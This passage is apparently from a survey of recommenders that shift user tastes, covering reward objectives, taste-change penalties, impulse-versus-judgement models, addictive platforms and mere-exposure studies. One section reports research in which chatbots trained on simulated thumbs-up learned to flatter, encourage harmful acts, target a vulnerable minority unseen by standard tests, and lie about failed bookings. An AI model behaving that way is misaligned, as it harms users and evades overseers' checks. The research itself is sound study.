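Companies have been optimising their recommenders over longer periods. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts* already described long-term optimisation as a growing trend in 2022. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes rewards for Pinterest's recommender, including a discounted sum of the engagement that follows a recommendation within the session. Another reward is based on the observation that retention depends on helping users connect with new use cases as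 well as on reinforcing their existing preferences. This comes close to an explicit reward for cultivating tastes, although a new use case could also be an interest the user already had but had never brought to Pinterest.

### Eight ways to judge a changing user

If the horizon can't solve the problem, a better objective might. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The table applies them to Nadia, assuming a long horizon and no adaptation. The recommender can always show A, always show B or show nothing, which counts as a rating of 0. The verdicts follow from the invented example and are not in the paper.

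| Objective | How it judges the showings | Choice for Nadia |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By her taste at the time of each showing | B |
| Final reward | All by the taste she ends up with | B |
| Initial reward | All by her starting taste | A |
| Natural shifts reward | By the taste she would have had without the recommender | A |
| Myopic reward | Only the next showing, by her taste at the time | A |
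| Constrained real-time reward | By her taste at the time, but her tastes must evolve as they would without the recommender | Nothing |
| Privileged reward | By one taste that the designer declares correct | Depends on the designer |
| ParetoUD | A policy must do at least as well as nothing by every taste she could reach, and no other such policy may dominate it | A or B |

Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning, which learn from trial and error to maximise total reward, implicitly use real-time reward. They liken the standard way of training chatbots on human comparisons to final reward, which creates an even stronger incentive to influence users. In Nadia's case, B overtakes A after six showings under undiscounted real-time reward but after three under final reward, because final reward scores even the early showings, which she didn't much enjoy,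 by her later enthusiasm for chess.

ParetoUD is the cautious test that only inaction passed in Bob's case. Nadia never comes to dislike either item, so both policies pass and neither dominates the other. The test rules out any policy that some version of her would reject outright, but it gives no basis for choosing between two harmless tastes.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight either permits undesirable influence or is too averse to risk. Their analysis assumes that the designer knows how tastes respond to the system. They say this strengthens the conclusion, since even with perfect knowledge the dispute over which taste should count remains. But the assumption also means that a designer can't use the paper to find out how much influence a given recommender has.

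### Penalising changes in taste

Carroll and colleagues (2022) propose that designers predict how a new policy will change users before deploying it, and penalise changes that they have no reason to trust. The penalised objective adds up three scores with equal weight. These measure how well the chosen items suit the user's current tastes, her initial tastes, and the tastes she would have developed under a recommender that picks at random. The random recommender stands in for having no recommender.

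In the simulation, a taste is an angle on a circle, and all users start near 130°. Their choices become more predictable around 80° and 270°, so a recommender can earn more from users it moves there. The users also adjust their own tastes towards ones that they expect to be easier to satisfy, an assumption from an economic model of chosen preferences. These are the cumulative scores, averaged over 1,000 simulated histories:

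| Policy | Current tastes | Initial tastes | Tastes under random picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Far-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Far-sighted, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without penalties, the far-sighted policy does better than the myopic one when judged by users' current tastes but worse when judged by their initial tastes, the same reversal as in Nadia's case. The myopic policy also draws users away from their initial tastes, though much less strongly.

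The penalty reduces the far-sighted policy's engagement by about 30%, to below even that of the unpenalised myopic policy. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement from the penalty as slight, but a company would notice a 30% drop. The penalised policy's high total across the three columns isn't independent evidence that users are better off, because the training maximised that total.

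A real designer can't observe tastes, so they also trained a neural network on simulated users' choices to infer tastes and predict how they would change. The network correctly ranked the penalised far-sighted policy above the unpenalised one. But it overestimated the unpenalised policy's score by initial tastes, putting it at 1.28 when the true figure was −0.08. This kind of error is dangerous because it makes a manipulative policy look harmless.

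The method needs past data from varied policies, and the designer must specify how tastes lead to choices. Carroll and colleagues also picked a setting in which manipulation would increase engagement, so the simulation can't show how often it does so in practice. Using random picks as the neutral case is also questionable, because under mere exposure a random feed pulls Nadia's taste towards the average of the catalogue, and it isn't obvious why that average should be the standard for her taste.

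### Language models trained on user feedback

A chatbot can influence its user with arguments and flattery as well as by selecting items. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models to earn a thumbs up from simulated users. They mainly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Llama-3-8B-Instruct also simulated the users and gave the ratings, except in one setting where the ratings came from GPT-4o-mini.

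In conversations about personal problems, the simulated users wanted encouragement for things like drug use or theft, and the model learned to give it. Here the model simply served a desire the users already had. Another setting comes closer to cultivating a taste. A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and if she does, the simulator makes the experience pleasant, which can raise her later ratings. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks and greatly increased the share of users who went ahead. Williams and colleagues concede that this setup is unrealistic.

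They also reran the personal-problem conversations with only 2% of users rewarding harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from descriptions of their character and gave them harmful encouragement, while behaving properly with almost everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity showed no difference from the original model. A policy can therefore treat a few users very badly without this showing in an average over all users.

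Neither remedy they tried was reliable. Mixing in safety data, even as three quarters of the training set, improved the model's test scores but made little difference to the harmful behaviour in the personal-problem conversations. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations helped more, but in a booking task the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and started talking users out of booking.

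All this happened with horizons of one or two steps. Runs with up to ten steps did not produce significantly more harm, but Williams and colleagues attribute that to unstable training, so we can infer little from the comparison about what a better long-horizon method would learn. None of the experiments involved real users. They show that a model can learn to find a weakness in the source of its reward when the experimenters have put one there.

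### Users who push back

*The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models users who can choose whether to click on recommendations. A user who always clicks drifts from her initial opinion towards the recommendations, while one who gradually clicks less drifts back towards her initial opinion. If a user cares enough about keeping her initial opinion, always clicking can leave her worse off than not using the platform.

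A follow-up, *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025), compares the two habits over finite periods as well as in the long run. A user who keeps reducing her clicks eventually stops clicking, so she loses what she enjoyed about the content. She is still better off if she puts enough weight on her initial opinion, and this can be true well before she stops clicking. Such a user makes cultivation less worthwhile for the platform, because it never gets the later engagement that was meant to make up for the early loss. But she has to notice that her opinion is drifting, and mere exposure may change it without her noticing.

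### What the recommender has to learn

A myopic recommender only has to predict how Nadia would rate each item now. To predict that showing her B increases engagement in the long run, a far-sighted recommender also needs estimates of how fast exposure changes her taste, how strongly her taste reverts and how high her rating of B can go. Showing her A provides almost no information about these three quantities.

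Suppose the recommender shows Nadia B. Her rating rises from 0.45 to 0.63 after one showing, and the recommender can calculate γ from this rise if it knows the item vectors. It can't yet estimate adaptation, because Nadia was at her baseline when she watched. The next rating is 0.79 without adaptation, 0.77 if α is 0.1 and 0.73 if α is 0.36, the case where cultivation never increases engagement overall. A little noise would hide these differences, so the recommender may have to collect many poor ratings before it can determine whether cultivating the taste will be worthwhile.

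The task is much easier if the recommender already knows how recommendations and other people affect users. *Bandits Under The Influence* (2020) assumes this, so the recommender has to learn only each user's starting tastes. The expected reward is then a linear function of these unknowns, so standard bandit algorithms could be used, though their performance guarantees need new proofs.

In *Explore-then-Commit for Nonstationary Linear Bandits with Latent Dynamics*, Choi, Sattar and colleagues (2025) drop that assumption. Their recommender cannot observe the user's state, and the effects of past actions on that state and of the state on rewards are unknown. It acts at random for a while to estimate these effects, then commits to the best sequence of actions it can compute. Even with perfect estimates, finding the best sequence is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case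 in reasonable time, so they use an approximation.

*Block Optimism for Nonstationary Bandits with Latent Linear Dynamics* (Hwang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) shows that the recommender can keep learning while it collects reward. It only needs to learn how much an action taken one, two or more rounds ago adds to the current reward, and can do so without recovering the hidden state. Under mere exposure with γ = 0.1, those weights are 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on. The method assumes that the influence of past actions fades geometrically, as it does here, so it can ignore all but the most recent ones. It then plans actions in blocks and favours blocks that might yield a very high reward.

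The usual measure of success is *regret*, the shortfall from the best sequence a fully informed planner could have fixed in advance. Over T rounds, regret grows roughly as the square root of T, compared with T^(2/3) for exploring first and then committing. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a million rounds would give a regret of 1,000 rather than 10,000.

The proof assumes that a computer can find the most promising block exactly, and the only tests use two synthetic systems with three numbers per action. The number of unknowns grows with the square of that figure, so with a memory of eight rounds, three numbers per action give 72 unknowns and a hundred would give 80,000. The method also assumes that the user's state starts at zero, so it would need extending to allow for Nadia's existing tastes. Regret here counts only lost engagement, so when cultivating a taste increases engagement, an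 algorithm with low regret has become good at cultivating it.

A recommender can cultivate a taste without an explicit model of taste. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system trained on long-run engagement has to capture users' changing preferences implicitly, as part of predicting what will earn reward.

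## Models of users whose impulses and judgement differ

A recommender can raise engagement at a user's expense even if her tastes never change, because people sometimes watch things they would rather not. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare this to a party where a guest eats most of a bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that she loves chips and refill the bowl, when she was hoping he would move it away. If she had emptied a bowl of salad, refilling it would have been fine. Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023), in *Human bias in algorithm design*, argue more generally that algorithms that learn preferences from behaviour get them wrong when psychological biases affect that behaviour.

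### One session, two selves

Kleinberg and colleagues divide the user into an impulsive self, "system 1", and a reflective self, "system 2". Suppose Alice has a video feed that plays one item after another.

1. Her reflective self decides whether to open the feed. It predicts what the whole session will be worth, including the part it won't control.
2. While her reflective self is interested, each item is worth v to it on average. Each item also costs W, the value of whatever else she could be doing.
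3. After each item, her reflective self stays interested with probability q. Otherwise it has had enough, and further items are worth nothing to it.
4. With probability p, an item appeals to her impulsive self, and she goes straight on to the next one. Her reflective self gets to choose between staying and leaving only when an item lacks this appeal.

Kleinberg and colleagues call p the *moreishness* of the content. A session has two phases. The first lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each is worth v − W. The second lasts until an item fails to hook her, which takes p/(1 − p) items on average, and each costs her W. So

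welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p).

Moreishness adds to the length and subtracts from welfare. If expected welfare is negative, Alice doesn't open the feed at all. With v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.8, the results are:

| Moreishness (p) | Items per session | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 10/11 | 15 | 0 |
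| 0.95 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the platform can vary only p, which measures how moreish the feed is, the feed with the longest sessions always leaves the user no better off than having no feed. As engineers make the feed more moreish, engagement climbs steadily until the user abruptly quits.

### Why good intentions don't help

The platform in this model cares only about Alice's welfare but can't observe it, so it maximises session length instead. This would be a sensible substitute if the feed had no moreishness (p = 0). In that case, raising q from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles both session length and welfare.

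But the platform can't tell from session lengths which parameter it has changed. Suppose one feed has q = 0.8 and p = 0.6, and another has q = 0.6 and p = 0.8. Sessions average 6.5 items in both, and even the full distribution of session lengths is the same, because the two phases have swapped lengths. Yet Alice's welfare is 8.5 in the first feed and 1 in the second.

Moreish content can be good for her, since a gripping video may also be a better one. Suppose an item's value rises with its moreishness, so that v = 3 + p. Welfare then rises from 10 at p = 0 to about 11.5 at p = 0.55, before falling to zero at p = 0.94. A platform that started at p = 0 and raised it would at first be right to treat longer sessions as a sign of higher welfare. If it kept raising p until engagement peaked, sessions would last nearly 20 items and the benefit would be gone.

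Engagement can also be a poor guide to welfare when the user has no impulsive self. Suppose Alice wants to fix a tap. With a short series of good videos (v = 3, q = 0.8), she watches five items and gets a welfare of 10. With a padded series (v = 1.5, q = 0.9), she watches ten items and gets a welfare of 5. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the most engaging feed is worse for the user than another available feed, it is either more moreish than the best feed or holds her interest for longer with less valuable items.

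They also show that maximising engagement can do little harm if no content is very moreish and all of it has similar value. For instance, if p never exceeds 0.1 and every item has an average value of 3, the loss is at most a third of a point.

Expected welfare in the model never falls below zero, because Alice predicts her own behaviour correctly and can refuse to open the feed. The assumption that she predicts correctly is generous. If she thought p was 0.8 when it was 0.95, she would expect a welfare of 6 and get −9. Kleinberg and colleagues mention that her judgement may also be bypassed if a friend sends her a video from the platform before she has decided to visit it.

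### How a platform could detect moreishness

The platform could learn more by asking users about their sessions. If p is 0.9 in the example, average welfare rises with session length up to nine items, then falls, and is negative for sessions of 22 items or more. If surveys showed that pattern, the platform could infer that its content was valuable but too moreish. It could also compare session lengths with the number of visits. Longer sessions from fewer visitors suggest moreishness, while a better feed should increase both measures.

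Interface features provide further clues. Autoplay makes the reflective self less likely to regain control, so it should increase viewing of moreish content most. A suggested break should do the opposite, because Alice may leave if only impulse was keeping her there, but will carry on if she is still interested.

This test can fail if the recommender learns during the experiment. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* describes a "sleep reminder" campaign on a large short-video platform that was meant to reduce late-night use but produced a sustained rise in both late-night and overall use. The proposed explanation is that the recommender learned from people's responses to the campaign. The original content could therefore have been moreish even if viewing rose after a break reminder.

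The number of suggestions on the screen matters too. If each thumbnail has a 10% chance of hooking Alice's impulsive self, the chance that at least one does is 41% with five thumbnails and 65% with ten. More thumbnails also give her reflective self better options, so the best number for her may be more than one. Choosing the number that maximises engagement will often give her too many. But Kleinberg and colleagues construct a case where it gives her too few, because a wider choice makes her more selective about when to stay.

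### Steering the recommender by refusing

Alice could try to teach the recommender what she wants. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) examines when this is worth the effort. In the model, the user's reflective self decides whether to engage with each recommendation, and the impulsive self decides for how long. The recommender maximises engagement, with its own discount factor, and updates its estimate of the user's type after each acceptance or refusal.

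One of Shirali's examples is a person who wants calm music while working but also loves a singer whose songs are distracting. Suppose she listens to 20 tracks once she starts on the singer, but only 10 once she starts on calm music. If she always accepts both, the recommender plays the singer. For calm music to produce more listening than the singer, she has to refuse the singer more than half the time.

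Whether that changes what the recommender plays first depends on the other listeners, because it has no information about her type at the start of a session. Suppose the others accept only the singer and also listen to 20 tracks. The recommender compares 10 tracks from each calm-music listener with 20 from each of the others, so it opens with calm music only if people like her make up at least about two thirds of the audience. They then don't have to refuse anything, because the recommender's choice already accounts for their refusal.

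If they are a smaller group, the recommender opens with the singer. Alice can refuse, which identifies her as a calm-music listener because the others never refuse the singer, and she gets calm music from then on. Say a round of the singer is worth 4 to her and a round of calm music is worth 5. Refusing costs her 4 now and gains her 1 in every later round, so it pays only if her discount factor is above 0.8. Shirali expresses this as an *effective horizon*, 1 divided by (1 − discount factor), which has to satisfy

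effective horizon > value of calm music / (value of calm music − value of singer).

Here the horizon must exceed 5 rounds. If the singer were worth 4.5, the horizon would have to exceed 10 rounds, because Alice would give up more now for a smaller improvement later. Listeners with shorter horizons accept the singer every time.

A button that signals disinterest makes this easier, even if pressing it is slightly annoying. If each press lowers her utility by 0.5, Alice can listen to the singer about half the time and press the button to reveal her type. The required horizon falls from 5 rounds to 3.5. One corollary in the paper reverses the condition for this strategy, but the theorem it comes from gives the correct one.

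Shirali assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the recommender knows the strategy of every type of user. In practice, a recommender may treat a refusal as boredom with one song, and Alice might have to refuse many times. Refusing is also harder in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, where she can start the next item on impulse before she has a chance to decide.

*Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) models a group of users who coordinate to misreport their tastes and so change what a recommender promotes. If the platform's payoff is the total of all reported ratings, a successful campaign can raise that payoff above what honest ratings would give.

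### Temptation and the alternatives to the feed

Even a recommender that could identify what was good for Alice couldn't make her watch it. In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024) report that one of them ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* as a first DVD from Netflix and returned it unwatched four months later. That author finally watched it on a 15-hour flight, with little else to do.

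In their model, each item has an *enrichment* value, which is what the user genuinely wants from it, and a *temptation* value, which is its immediate appeal. She picks the option with the highest weighted average of the two. Her options always include something off the platform.

Suppose Alice puts a weight of 0.25 on enrichment and 0.75 on temptation. She might choose among these options (the numbers are invented):

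| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture | 8 | 1 | 2.75 |
| Popular science show | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Cat videos | 1 | 8 | 6.25 |
| Online gambling (off the platform) | 0 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Studying for an exam (off the platform) | 9 | 1 | 3 |

If her alternative is gambling, she will turn down the lecture and gamble, so the best recommendation is the science show, which is just tempting enough to keep her. If her alternative is studying, the science show would distract her from something better, so the platform should recommend the lecture, because she will turn it down and study.

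Adding an option can therefore make her worse off. If the platform offers all three items, she chooses the cat videos and gets an enrichment of 1. In standard models, an extra suggestion doesn't harm a user, because she ignores it if she doesn't want it.

Anwar and colleagues prove that the best policy recommends, in each round, the item with the highest expected enrichment once the user has compared it with her alternative. The platform doesn't need to plan ahead, partly because tastes don't change in their model. The proof assumes that the platform knows everything except which alternative the user has at that moment.

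A real platform would have to estimate enrichment and temptation. Anwar and colleagues do this by comparing clicks with ratings, assuming that people give enrichment more weight when they rate an item than when they choose it. The platform would also have to measure how enriching users' alternatives are, which it could do with a survey.

Their method beat every other recommender in simulations, including those based on clicks, ratings and enrichment alone. When the platform's items were more enriching than users' other activities, the click-based recommender did better than the one based on enrichment because it kept users away from those activities.

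They also tested the method on real film ratings from MovieLens, a recommendation website. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because nobody watched the films that the method recommended. The data don't record which films users saw recommended and which they chose, so Anwar and colleagues simulated those records. They then estimated temptation with their own model and treated the estimates as the truth when comparing recommenders.

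### Platforms that choose how addictive to be

These three models take the alternatives to a platform as given. In *Addictive Platforms*, Ichihashi and Kim (2022) add competition between platforms that earn money from attention. Each platform chooses its level of *addictiveness*. A higher level makes joining less worthwhile but makes an extra minute more attractive to someone who has joined. They motivate this assumption with a story about habits, in which a far-sighted self decides what to join and short-sighted selves later decide how to spend the time.

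In their numerical example, a user who gives a platform with addictiveness d an amount of attention a gets 1 − e^(−(a − d)) from it. Each unit of attention also costs her 0.5. She can join as many platforms as she likes, but her total attention has a limit. Solving the example for two limits gives:

| Attention limit | Addictiveness, one platform | Addictiveness, two platforms | Welfare, one platform | Welfare, two platforms |
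|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| 1.0 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.07 |

When the user's attention is limited to 0.5, she spends all of it even if the service isn't addictive, so a monopolist gains nothing by making it addictive. Two platforms can still take attention from each other, and competition makes her worse off. When the limit is 1.0, a monopolist raises addictiveness until she barely wants to join. A second platform then helps her, because she can threaten each platform with using only its rival.

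The monopolist chooses zero addictiveness only because the model assumes that it breaks ties in the user's favour, since a slightly more addictive service would earn the same. Ichihashi and Kim show that competition can still do harm without this assumption if making a service addictive costs money. Platforms may then also benefit from agreeing to a common cap on addictiveness.

A time limit can help by changing what platforms build. If the law lowered the user's time limit from 1.0 to 0.69, the monopolist would reduce addictiveness to zero and the user's welfare would rise from 0 to 0.15. With two platforms, a limit on total time cannot remove addictiveness completely, because the platforms still compete for shares of that time, but it can reduce addictiveness if the user had spare attention before the limit. A suitable limit on time spent on each platform would remove addictiveness completely.

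Users won't change a platform's design by setting their own limits, because one person's limit has too little effect. In this model, a user has no other reason to set a limit, because once she has joined, she already divides her time in the way that suits her best. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, by contrast, a timer that returned control to Alice's reflective self would help her even if the feed stayed the same.

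A platform that charges a subscription instead of selling attention has no incentive to make its service addictive, but users have to pay, and a monopolist sets the price equal to a user's entire benefit. Ichihashi and Kim also find that if total attention is fixed and users lose nothing by giving it, users of two or more competing platforms are better off with free, addictive services than with paid ones.

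### What the models assume and what would reveal a gap

| Model | Reflective self decides | Impulse affects | Possible evidence of a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kleinberg and colleagues | Whether to visit, and whether to leave when impulse is quiet | Whether she continues | Longer sessions with fewer visits or lower satisfaction |
| Shirali | Whether to accept each recommendation | How long she stays with it | Refusals of items that she uses for a long time when she accepts them |
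| Anwar and colleagues | Nothing alone, but enrichment influences each choice | Which item she chooses | Items with many clicks and low ratings |
| Ichihashi and Kim | Which platforms to join, in the habit version | How much time she gives each one | Fewer people joining while members spend longer |

None of this evidence is conclusive. For example, a new rival could draw away casual users, leaving a platform with fewer but keener users even though its addictiveness hasn't changed. All four models hold tastes fixed, so none of them would distinguish a feed that exploits Alice's weakness for football clips from one that created that weakness.

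### Which self should count?

Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that one could describe a person as having two inconsistent sets of preferences, but they choose to treat the reflective self's preferences as the real ones. Their model also gives each item a value to the impulsive self, but the welfare formula leaves it out. In the feed with p = 0.9, Alice watches nine items on average after her reflective self has had enough, and each one lowers her welfare by 1. If those items gave her pleasure worth more than 1 each, and that pleasure counted, the extra viewing would be good for her.

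A user's reflective judgement can also be mistaken. Whoever ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* may have wanted to see it, or to be the kind of person who watches it. Someone who regrets every idle evening may be too hard on herself.

Anwar and colleagues reply that their recommender imposes no outside moral standard, and that any recommender has to serve one self or the other. They are right that maximising engagement isn't neutral, because it favours whichever self is in control when the user clicks, but this doesn't show that a recommender should serve the reflective self.

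They also suggest letting users choose between the two kinds of recommender at the start, and predict that users would always choose the one they propose, because it serves the self that makes the choice. This prediction is nearly circular. If the platform asked Alice at one in the morning, halfway through the match highlights, she might choose the other recommender.

A better reply is that the reflective self can take the impulsive one into account. Alice can plan an hour of silly videos because she knows she enjoys them, whereas her impulses respond only to the next clip. Kleinberg and colleagues' model doesn't restrict v to high-minded pursuits, so v can include the value she places on having fun. Her reflective self therefore has a better claim to speak for her as a whole, as long as she isn't ashamed of pleasures that do her no harm.

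Some arguments against maximising engagement don't depend on this dispute. When Alice wants to fix her tap, both her selves could agree that the short series is better, but a platform that maximises session length would still show her the padded one.

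## Experiments and listening records on repeated exposure

A model in which exposure changes tastes needs an estimate of how large the change is, which psychologists have been trying to measure for decades. Zajonc (1968), in *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, argued that seeing something repeatedly, without any reward, is enough to improve a person's attitude towards it.

In three of his experiments, participants looked at ten unfamiliar stimuli for about two seconds at a time over 86 trials. They saw two stimuli at each of five frequencies (1, 2, 5, 10 and 25 times). They then rated all ten, along with two they had never seen, on a seven-point scale, numbered here from 0 to 6. Different participants saw the same stimulus at different frequencies, so one unusually attractive stimulus could not produce the result.

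| Stimuli | What participants rated | Never seen | Seen 25 times | Stimuli that showed the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented "Turkish" words | How good the meaning was | 2.56 | 3.61 | 12 of 12 |
| Chinese-like characters | How good the meaning was | 2.67 | 3.78 | 11 of 12 |
| Yearbook photographs of men | How much they might like him | 2.79 | 3.61 | 9 of 12 |

Twenty-five exposures raised attitudes by about one point. Attitudes rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so going from one exposure to five raised them about as much as going from five to 25. Each exposure also adds less than the one before under the linear exposure rule.

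This pattern may explain why other psychologists found no effect when they repeated ordinary English words. Ten more exposures hardly matter to someone who has already seen a word a thousand times. A feed should likewise influence users' tastes most when it shows them things that are new to them.

Only the experiments with photographs measured liking directly, and their results were the least consistent. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes a later study of faces that found no mere-exposure effect. The researchers suspected that people may be reluctant to say they like or dislike a stranger based only on a face.

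### Where liking peaks

Zajonc stopped at 25 exposures and left open whether attitudes would eventually turn negative. *Liking and Memory for Musical Stimuli as a Function of Exposure* (Szpunar, Schellenberg and Pliner, 2004) reports that some later experimenters found boredom after a handful of exposures and others found none after 80. In one case, liking for reproductions of artworks rose over five exposures and then fell, but when the same experimenters used nonsense syllables and photographs of men, liking didn't fall.

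Robert Bornstein's 1989 meta-analysis of two decades of these experiments helps to explain the variation. Szpunar and colleagues summarise its findings: the effect is stronger when stimuli are complex, when different stimuli are mixed instead of one being repeated on its own, when exposures are brief and relatively few, and when some time passes before people give their ratings. Increases in liking often level off after about ten exposures. Bornstein and D'Agostino (1992) note in *Stimulus Recognition and the Mere Exposure Effect* that the meta-analysis also found much larger effects for stimuli people perceived without awareness. A feed of short, varied clips meets several of the favourable conditions, though its users are usually aware of what they watch.

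Montoya, Horton and colleagues (2017), in *A re-examination of the mere exposure effect*, combined 268 curves from 81 articles. On average, people's evaluations rose with repetition and then fell, in an *inverted U*. This pattern appeared for all kinds of visual stimuli, but for sounds the fitted curve fell before it rose. The inverted U also appeared for exposures shorter than ten seconds or longer than a minute, but not for those in between.

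That makes the inverted U harder to apply to music. In a review by Chmiel and Schubert, 50 of 57 music studies were compatible with the inverted U. This is fairly weak support, because they also counted studies that found only part of the curve, so a steady rise or a steady fall could qualify.

### Why liking rises and falls

The psychologist Daniel Berlyne explained the inverted U with two opposing processes. People are wary of unfamiliar things, and repeated harmless exposure reduces their wariness but increases their boredom. Liking peaks when one more exposure adds as much boredom as it removes wariness. Zajonc found some support for the fading wariness when he measured electrical changes in participants' skin, a sign of arousal. Their response to a nonsense word shrank over its first seven or eight appearances and then levelled off.

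A rival account relies on *perceptual fluency*, the ease with which people process something they have met before. On this account, people mistake the ease for a quality of the thing itself and so think they like it, but if they recognise the thing, they realise why it feels easy and discount the feeling. In a 1980 experiment, participants saw polygons for a thousandth of a second each. They later preferred those polygons to new ones 60% of the time, although they picked out the familiar polygon only 48% of the time, no better than guessing.

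Szpunar and colleagues played 50 students short piano sequences 4, 16 or 64 times. One group counted the notes, while a second group followed a story in one ear and heard the piano faintly in the other ear. The background listeners liked a sequence more if they had heard it more often. The note-counters became almost certain which sequences they had heard, but their liking ratings stayed between 3.72 and 3.85 on a scale from 1 to 7.

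With recordings of real music, attentive listeners' liking followed an inverted U, while background listeners again preferred what they had heard most.

Fluency explains why background listeners came to like the music more, since they were less likely to recognise it. It explains less well why attentive listeners' liking for real music rose at first, even as their recognition improved. Berlyne's account explains that rise, but it also implies that people would get bored counting the notes of the same short sequence 64 times, and their liking didn't fall. Montoya and colleagues conclude that no existing model adequately explains the evidence.

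The dispute matters for advertising. In an experiment cited by Curmei and colleagues, each extra look at pictures of an invented product raised the rated attractiveness of its proportions by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. When the pictures drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was, the gain was only 0.03 points. If fluency causes the effect, repeated advertisements may work best when viewers don't notice the repetition.

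Repetition may also affect what people choose. Zajonc describes an experiment in which women chose between boxes of stockings labelled with nonsense syllables, and tended to take the box whose label they had seen more often. But Schmidt and Eisend's 2015 meta-analysis of advertising repetition found that attitudes towards the brand followed an inverted U, improving with repeated exposure and then worsening.

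### Enjoyment that fades within minutes

Studies of adaptation often find that enjoyment falls from the start. Besides the song that lost 15 points on a 100-point scale in under a minute, Curmei and colleagues cite three examples:

- Paintings lost about 12 points over three 15-second viewings.
- Pictures from an image search lost between 1.75 and 7.75 points over six 10-second viewings, depending on the kind of picture.
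- Stickers that students had chosen and stuck on everyday objects lost 4.5 points over three days.

The song lost more than three times as much in a minute as the stickers did in three days, so time alone doesn't explain the fall. The amount of attention may matter more, although comparing different stimuli from different studies is risky.

These results don't necessarily contradict Zajonc's. His participants saw each stimulus for two seconds, mixed in with others, and rated it only afterwards. The listeners heard one song without a break and rated it as it played. Ratings of Zajonc's stimuli also started below the middle of the scale, so they had plenty of room to rise, while the students had picked stickers they presumably already liked. Repetition could well increase people's liking for something new and mildly off-putting but reduce it for something they already like a lot.

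If continuous exposure reduces enjoyment, a break should restore some of it. In experiments, Nelson and Meyvis found that people enjoyed a pleasant experience more when something interrupted it, even though they preferred to avoid interruptions. A recommender that learns from people's choices would therefore tend to leave out breaks that would benefit them.

### Repeat listening on Deezer

Music streaming services provide far more data than laboratory experiments, and the data come from people listening to real songs. In *Discovery Dynamics*, Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin (2022) followed 125,000 users for two months after the release of seven albums. They kept only cases where a user encountered the same track at least 40 times, and treated playing it for 30 seconds or more as a sign of interest.

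They fitted a *probit* model, which turns a score into a probability. The score for exposure number x was

0.7952 + 0.0048x − 0.0002x².

The score peaks at x = 12, fairly close to Bornstein's ten. The fitted curve rises very little before the peak and falls several times further after it. Converted to listening probabilities, the scores are about 78.9% at the second exposure, 79.5% at the twelfth and 75% at the fortieth. These percentages are approximate because the published coefficients are rounded, and Sguerra and colleagues acknowledge that the curve doesn't fit the data perfectly.

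For classic rock albums at least 25 years old, listening only declined. That makes sense if most listeners already knew the songs and were no longer wary of them. Listeners aged 21 or under started with less interest in the new songs than older listeners did, then showed a sharper rise and a sharper fall.

Deezer listeners chose what to replay, so it is unclear whether repeated plays made them like a song more or they replayed songs they already liked. Zajonc raised a similar problem about roses. People may like roses because there are so many, or growers may plant so many because people like them. He removed this ambiguity in his experiments by assigning exposures himself.

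Self-selection can produce a rising curve even if nobody's liking changes. Suppose 50 fans finish a new song 90% of the time and 50 casual listeners finish it 50% of the time, and anyone who skips it never plays it again. The share of remaining listeners who finish is 70% on the first play, 76% on the second and 81% on the third, because the casual listeners drop out faster.

*Discovery Dynamics* avoids this by following the same people from the first exposure to the fortieth. But people who hear a song 40 times in two months are mostly fans, and anyone who came to dislike it early is missing from the curve.

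In *Ex2Vec*, Sguerra and colleagues instead grouped listeners by their total number of exposures to a song. Every group played more than 80% of the track on about 62% of first exposures. Listening then declined in the group with 5 to 16 exposures, but followed an inverted U in the groups with more, peaking higher as the number of exposures increased.

Repetition may have increased their liking, or people who happened to grow fond of the song may have replayed it while the others stopped. Grouping people by their eventual number of plays can't distinguish these explanations, because that number partly depends on how their liking developed.

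*Uncertainty in Repeated Implicit Feedback as a Measure of Reliability* (Sguerra, Hennequin and colleagues, 2025) is a larger analysis, covering about 11 million interactions. Listeners were most likely to keep playing a song when they had heard it about ten times before. Fewer listeners reached higher counts, and they were presumably keener than average, so the true decline after this peak may be steeper. Listeners who are tired of a song also usually just don't put it on, and the logs don't record that.

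Recommenders commonly treat a high play count as strong evidence of liking. Sguerra and colleagues also tried weighting each play by how reliably listeners in general respond at that play count and after a gap of that length. On Deezer's data, the share of listeners' later discoveries that appeared in the recommender's top ten rose very slightly, from 2.39% to 2.47%.

A platform could get better evidence by randomly varying how often a new song comes up in people's playlists, then asking them how much they like it.

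### How often to repeat an item

If liking does follow an inverted U, a feed can work out how often to show something. Suppose Alice's liking for a new song after n showings is

2 + 0.8n − 0.05n²,

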